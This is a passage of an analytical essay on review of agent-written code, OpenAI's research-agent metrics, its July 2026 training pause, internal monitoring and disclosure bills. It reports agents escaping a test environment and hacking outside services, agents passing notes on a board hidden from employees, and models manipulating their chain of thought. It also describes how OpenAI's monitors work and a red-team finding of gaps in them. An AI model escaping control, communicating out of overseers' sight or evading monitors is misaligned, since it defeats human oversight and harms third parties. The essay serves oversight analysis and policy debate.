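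In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, however, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. So the projects that relied on agents evidently did less recorded review in general. People did comment differently on the agents' pull requests, where about a quarter of their comments were instructions to an agent, compared with 2% on the human ones.

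Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written pull requests. Projects seem to have become more careful as agents became more common, although another study the team cites found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

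Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer who told the agent to write it counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. That developer was the only person who examined the change in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests. The corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues say that both ways of counting are defensible. Excluding the developer is more useful for an audit, because someone who asked for a change may share the agent's misunderstanding of what it should do.

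An approval also doesn't prove that anyone read the code. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial start-up, relied on the company's two engineers to say whether they had read every changed line, because the records couldn't show it.

The GitHub results on review time are mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones, with less discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code. Both results could occur if reviewers approve easy changes quickly and argue at length over difficult ones.

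Defect rates are even harder to compare. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched the descriptions of saved changes for words about fixing bugs. They appeared in 55.4% of Claude Code's changes, 1.32 times the human rate in the same projects. The study's explanation is that developers give agents a lot of repair work, though the higher rate could also mean that Claude often has to fix its own mistakes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites studies that often found security vulnerabilities in AI-written code, and one that found it no worse than human code. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that agents write either buggier or safer code than people.

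### The case for reading less

If agents' code gets better and tests catch most of the remaining mistakes, a person may add little by reading every line. Wang argues that asking whether a human read the code is an "imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. On the Claude Code team, a change must pass tests and two automated reviews. The team then runs the checks again on the latest version of the code, and Anthropic's employees use the new version before customers do. If something breaks, engineers can quickly switch it off.

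The results so far support this approach. Between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to revert (undo) fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The number of failures matters more to users than the share, but a 20% increase is far smaller than the fivefold increase in the illustration above, so the assumption that bugs per line stay constant was probably too pessimistic for this team.

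Reverts are an incomplete measure because engineers often fix a bug with a new change instead of undoing the old one, so the team also tracks its incident rate. *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, from the software company Honeycomb, similarly describes merging about twice as many changes on its busiest days without lowering its standards. Both accounts come from companies describing their own success, and Anthropic also sells the tools.

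*Between the Commits* (2026) examined the session records of a project that Claude wrote entirely. Of 105 occasions when Claude generated code, 15 introduced an error, and Claude corrected all of these before committing the change. Four of the errors were in the program, eight were in the tests, and three were failures to update a test. The study covers one project and can't count errors that nobody found, but it suggests that running code catches many mistakes before a human reviewer would see them, and that someone needs to check the tests.

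Code review also helps people understand the system, and tests can't replace that. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps the whole codebase in their head. That was probably true of large programs long before agents, but people need to understand at least their own part to decide which changes are risky. One employee whom Anthropic quotes describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

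The argument for reading less of the code is strongest for products, where a serious bug soon brings complaints and engineers can undo the change. It is weaker for code that trains and evaluates models, where a mistake can produce a believable number that nobody complains about. For example, a change that accidentally disabled the plateau in the fictional researcher's learning-rate schedule could pass its tests and merge without causing an incident, so nobody would have a reason to revert it.

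## OpenAI's research agents and the July 2026 pause

Anthropic's figures mostly concern code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, covers more of the research process, including how many experiments people run and how often they have to steer their agents. It also describes how OpenAI restricted its research over the summer.

### The intern and the researcher

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has reached the goal. The definition doesn't include a minimum success rate or limit how much help the system may get, so outsiders can't easily check the claim.

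The agents in the shadow evaluations failed at choosing good questions and recognising dead ends. An intern in this sense doesn't have to do either, so a model could fail those evaluations and still qualify.

The next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that advances both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. OpenAI defines this goal less precisely. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Such a system would need much more research taste than the intern.

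### What the figures measure

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The ratio measures running time, although Kahn describes it as "more than three days of research output" per human day. An agent can run for eight hours without producing anything useful, or do a person's full day of work in ten minutes.

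At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000. Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing about $150 a day for the median researcher in June, followed by a steep climb from late July, and guesses that researchers had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model cost more, some of the increase may reflect its price rather than additional work. OpenAI also counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The spending is good evidence that people rely heavily on agents, but it doesn't show what the agents accomplish.

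In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of Codex, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over that period, so agents may explain only part of the increase. More experiments also give researchers more chances to mistake a lucky run for an improvement.

To measure success, OpenAI had an AI classifier examine the tasks researchers gave to agents and estimate how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. These tasks are shorter than the longest ones in the definition of an intern, and OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex.

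The intervention figure shows that long tasks often still need a person, but it is a poor measure of how carefully people check the work. A researcher might intervene to correct an error or because they have changed their mind, and one who never intervenes may have read all of the work or none of it. OpenAI also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may be the ones that most need an audit.

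OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research, using a scheme from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Output grew in every category between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring experiments. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI measured output in tokens. A decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. An agent can also make research decisions while coding, for example by picking the baseline.

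Researchers now ask one another for less technical help. Posts in one of the main support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. This saves time, but OpenAI may be losing an informal check, because a colleague who comes to fix a crash may also notice that the experiment makes no sense.

### How much there is to supervise

Each person has 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays, or 24.8 agent-hours, to supervise per workday, about as much as one agent running day and night. How long this takes depends on how much agent work a person can check in an hour. OpenAI doesn't give that number, so the ratios below are assumptions.

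| Agent-hours that a person can check in one hour | Time spent checking per workday |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | 8 hours |
| 5 | 5 hours |
| 10 | 2.5 hours |
| 20 | 1.2 hours |

At a ratio of ten to one, a person has six minutes to check an hour of an agent's work. The shadow-evaluation team spent over a hundred hours on its agents' logs, and the two main runs lasted six days each, so the analysis took roughly 20 minutes per hour of running time. A routine check should be quicker, because that team wanted to know why the agents failed. But at the team's rate, a researcher at OpenAI would have no time left for anything else.

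The checking burden is also growing. The ratio of agent time to human time more than tripled between the end of May and mid-August. If it tripled again, checking would take 7.4 hours a day, at one hour of checking for every ten hours of agent work.

These estimates could be too high, because an agent waiting for a training run produces little to read, and some agents spend their time checking other agents. Someone who uses $7,000 of model time a day probably has far more than the average 24.8 agent-hours to supervise, and a typical researcher has less. OpenAI could replace the assumed ratios with real ones by publishing how much of its agents' work people check and how many errors they find.

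### The July shutdown

On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company's models had broken out of a test environment that month and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI restored the training service with much tighter restrictions, and teams had to rework their experiments to fit them. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply.

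OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. According to Forlini, the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. Other research continued, and OpenAI used some of the computing that went to Astra in this period to test the new safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, says that the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

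### Where the computing power went

OpenAI added more restrictions in August. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its safety policy's "critical" level of hacking ability. From August 7, researchers could run Astra only in more secure environments.

Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall. From these figures we can work out how much total capacity changed. If Astra-class models had a share *a* of the capacity beforehand, then

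0.172 × (1 − *a*) = 0.85 × 0.592 × *a*

which gives an *a* of about 0.25. Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the capacity, and the total fell by only about 2%.

The restrictions therefore slowed work on one class of models but hardly reduced the amount of training. Experiments on other models also produce findings that need checking, and experiments per person reached a record in August. A lab that wanted to slow its research until the checks caught up would have to limit its total computing power or reserve the freed capacity for checking, for instance by rerunning important results with new random seeds. The July shutdown had a larger effect because it hit a service that many teams shared.

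OpenAI imposed the August restrictions for security reasons, and moving work to less dangerous models may be a good outcome for security. The figures cover one week at one company. They are counts of processors, so they don't measure whether the substitute experiments were as useful as the ones they replaced. OpenAI concludes that debates about the pace of AI should consider what happens to computing power that new controls free up.

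In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that no lab understands alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. But Pachocki also says that OpenAI focuses its research on self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and that the best argument for training smarter models quickly is defence against other AI. Kahn calls this reasoning circular, though it explains why Pachocki wants countries to coordinate, since a lab that slows down alone can expect its competitors to overtake it.

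### Monitoring as a form of audit

Before the summer, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. Forlini reports that agents had been leaving one another notes for months on a message board that employees didn't know about. The notes could have served as a trace log if anybody had known to look for them.

In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before a person responds. For the most urgent alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can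 establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the monitored computing.

Monitoring resembles the audits in earlier cases because it compares what an agent did with what it was supposed to do. Its advantage is that it works during the experiment, when people can still prevent harm. However, OpenAI's monitors mainly look for agents that overstep their permissions. An agent that tests a method with a single seed, or accidentally trains on the test data, breaks no security rule and may not raise an alarm. The same records could help with both kinds of audit, but someone would have to tell the investigators to look for bad science too.

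Monitoring also relies partly on the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write there, so that they have no incentive to hide anything. Pachocki says this evidence is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any. This makes research harder to audit too. In InnovationEval, for example, an agent's own notes showed why it kept repeating its training runs.

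In October, after a three-week exercise with extensive access to the company, Rein and Kaufman reported gaps in the monitoring system as it had existed in July (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026), but METR has not evaluated those fixes.

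### Proposals for disclosure

OpenAI published its research figures voluntarily and wants the law to require such reports from all leading developers. Its June policy proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), calls for public reports on how companies track progress towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up AI development. Companies would share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's centre for evaluating AI, and independent assessors would periodically examine them. Companies could leave out trade secrets, which might include much of what an auditor would want to know about their experiments.

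The law would also need to define recursive self-improvement clearly. The June proposal describes early signs of it in systems that already speed up AI development. Three months later, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote on OpenAI's behalf that the current acceleration "is not recursive self-improvement", and described the fully autonomous version as AI systems independently driving successive generations of AI. OpenAI would have a lot to report under the broader definition, but under the narrower one it might have nothing to report until people had largely left the process.

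A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that OpenAI's list of obligations "is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For example, companies need a shared measure before their reports can be compared. OpenAI counts agent-hours and Anthropic counts lines of code, so these figures don't show which company has automated more of its research.

Existing laws focus on risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with California law, explains how the company manages dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. In September, OpenAI said it would keep publishing its progress "even without such a requirement", which suggests that no law required it. It has also voluntarily started to publish reports of misbehaviour by its models, beginning with six cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

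Under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill in Congress, federal evaluators could request developers' estimates of how much AI-assisted development happens without human review, along with the methods behind them, MeriTalk reports. OpenAI's report gives no such estimate. But one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Harrigan, says in a statement on Capitol Releases that it puts no new mandates on companies. The disclosures would apply only to developers that voluntarily agree to government testing, and they would go to the government, with no guarantee that the public would see them. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill, H.R. 10180, as introduced.

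In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). The definition would matter even more in that bill than in a disclosure rule, because a broad one could outlaw what OpenAI and Anthropic already do every day.

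By early December, Congress was considering three broader proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator to evaluate advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. Outside checks may begin before any of these proposals becomes law, because the White House has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.
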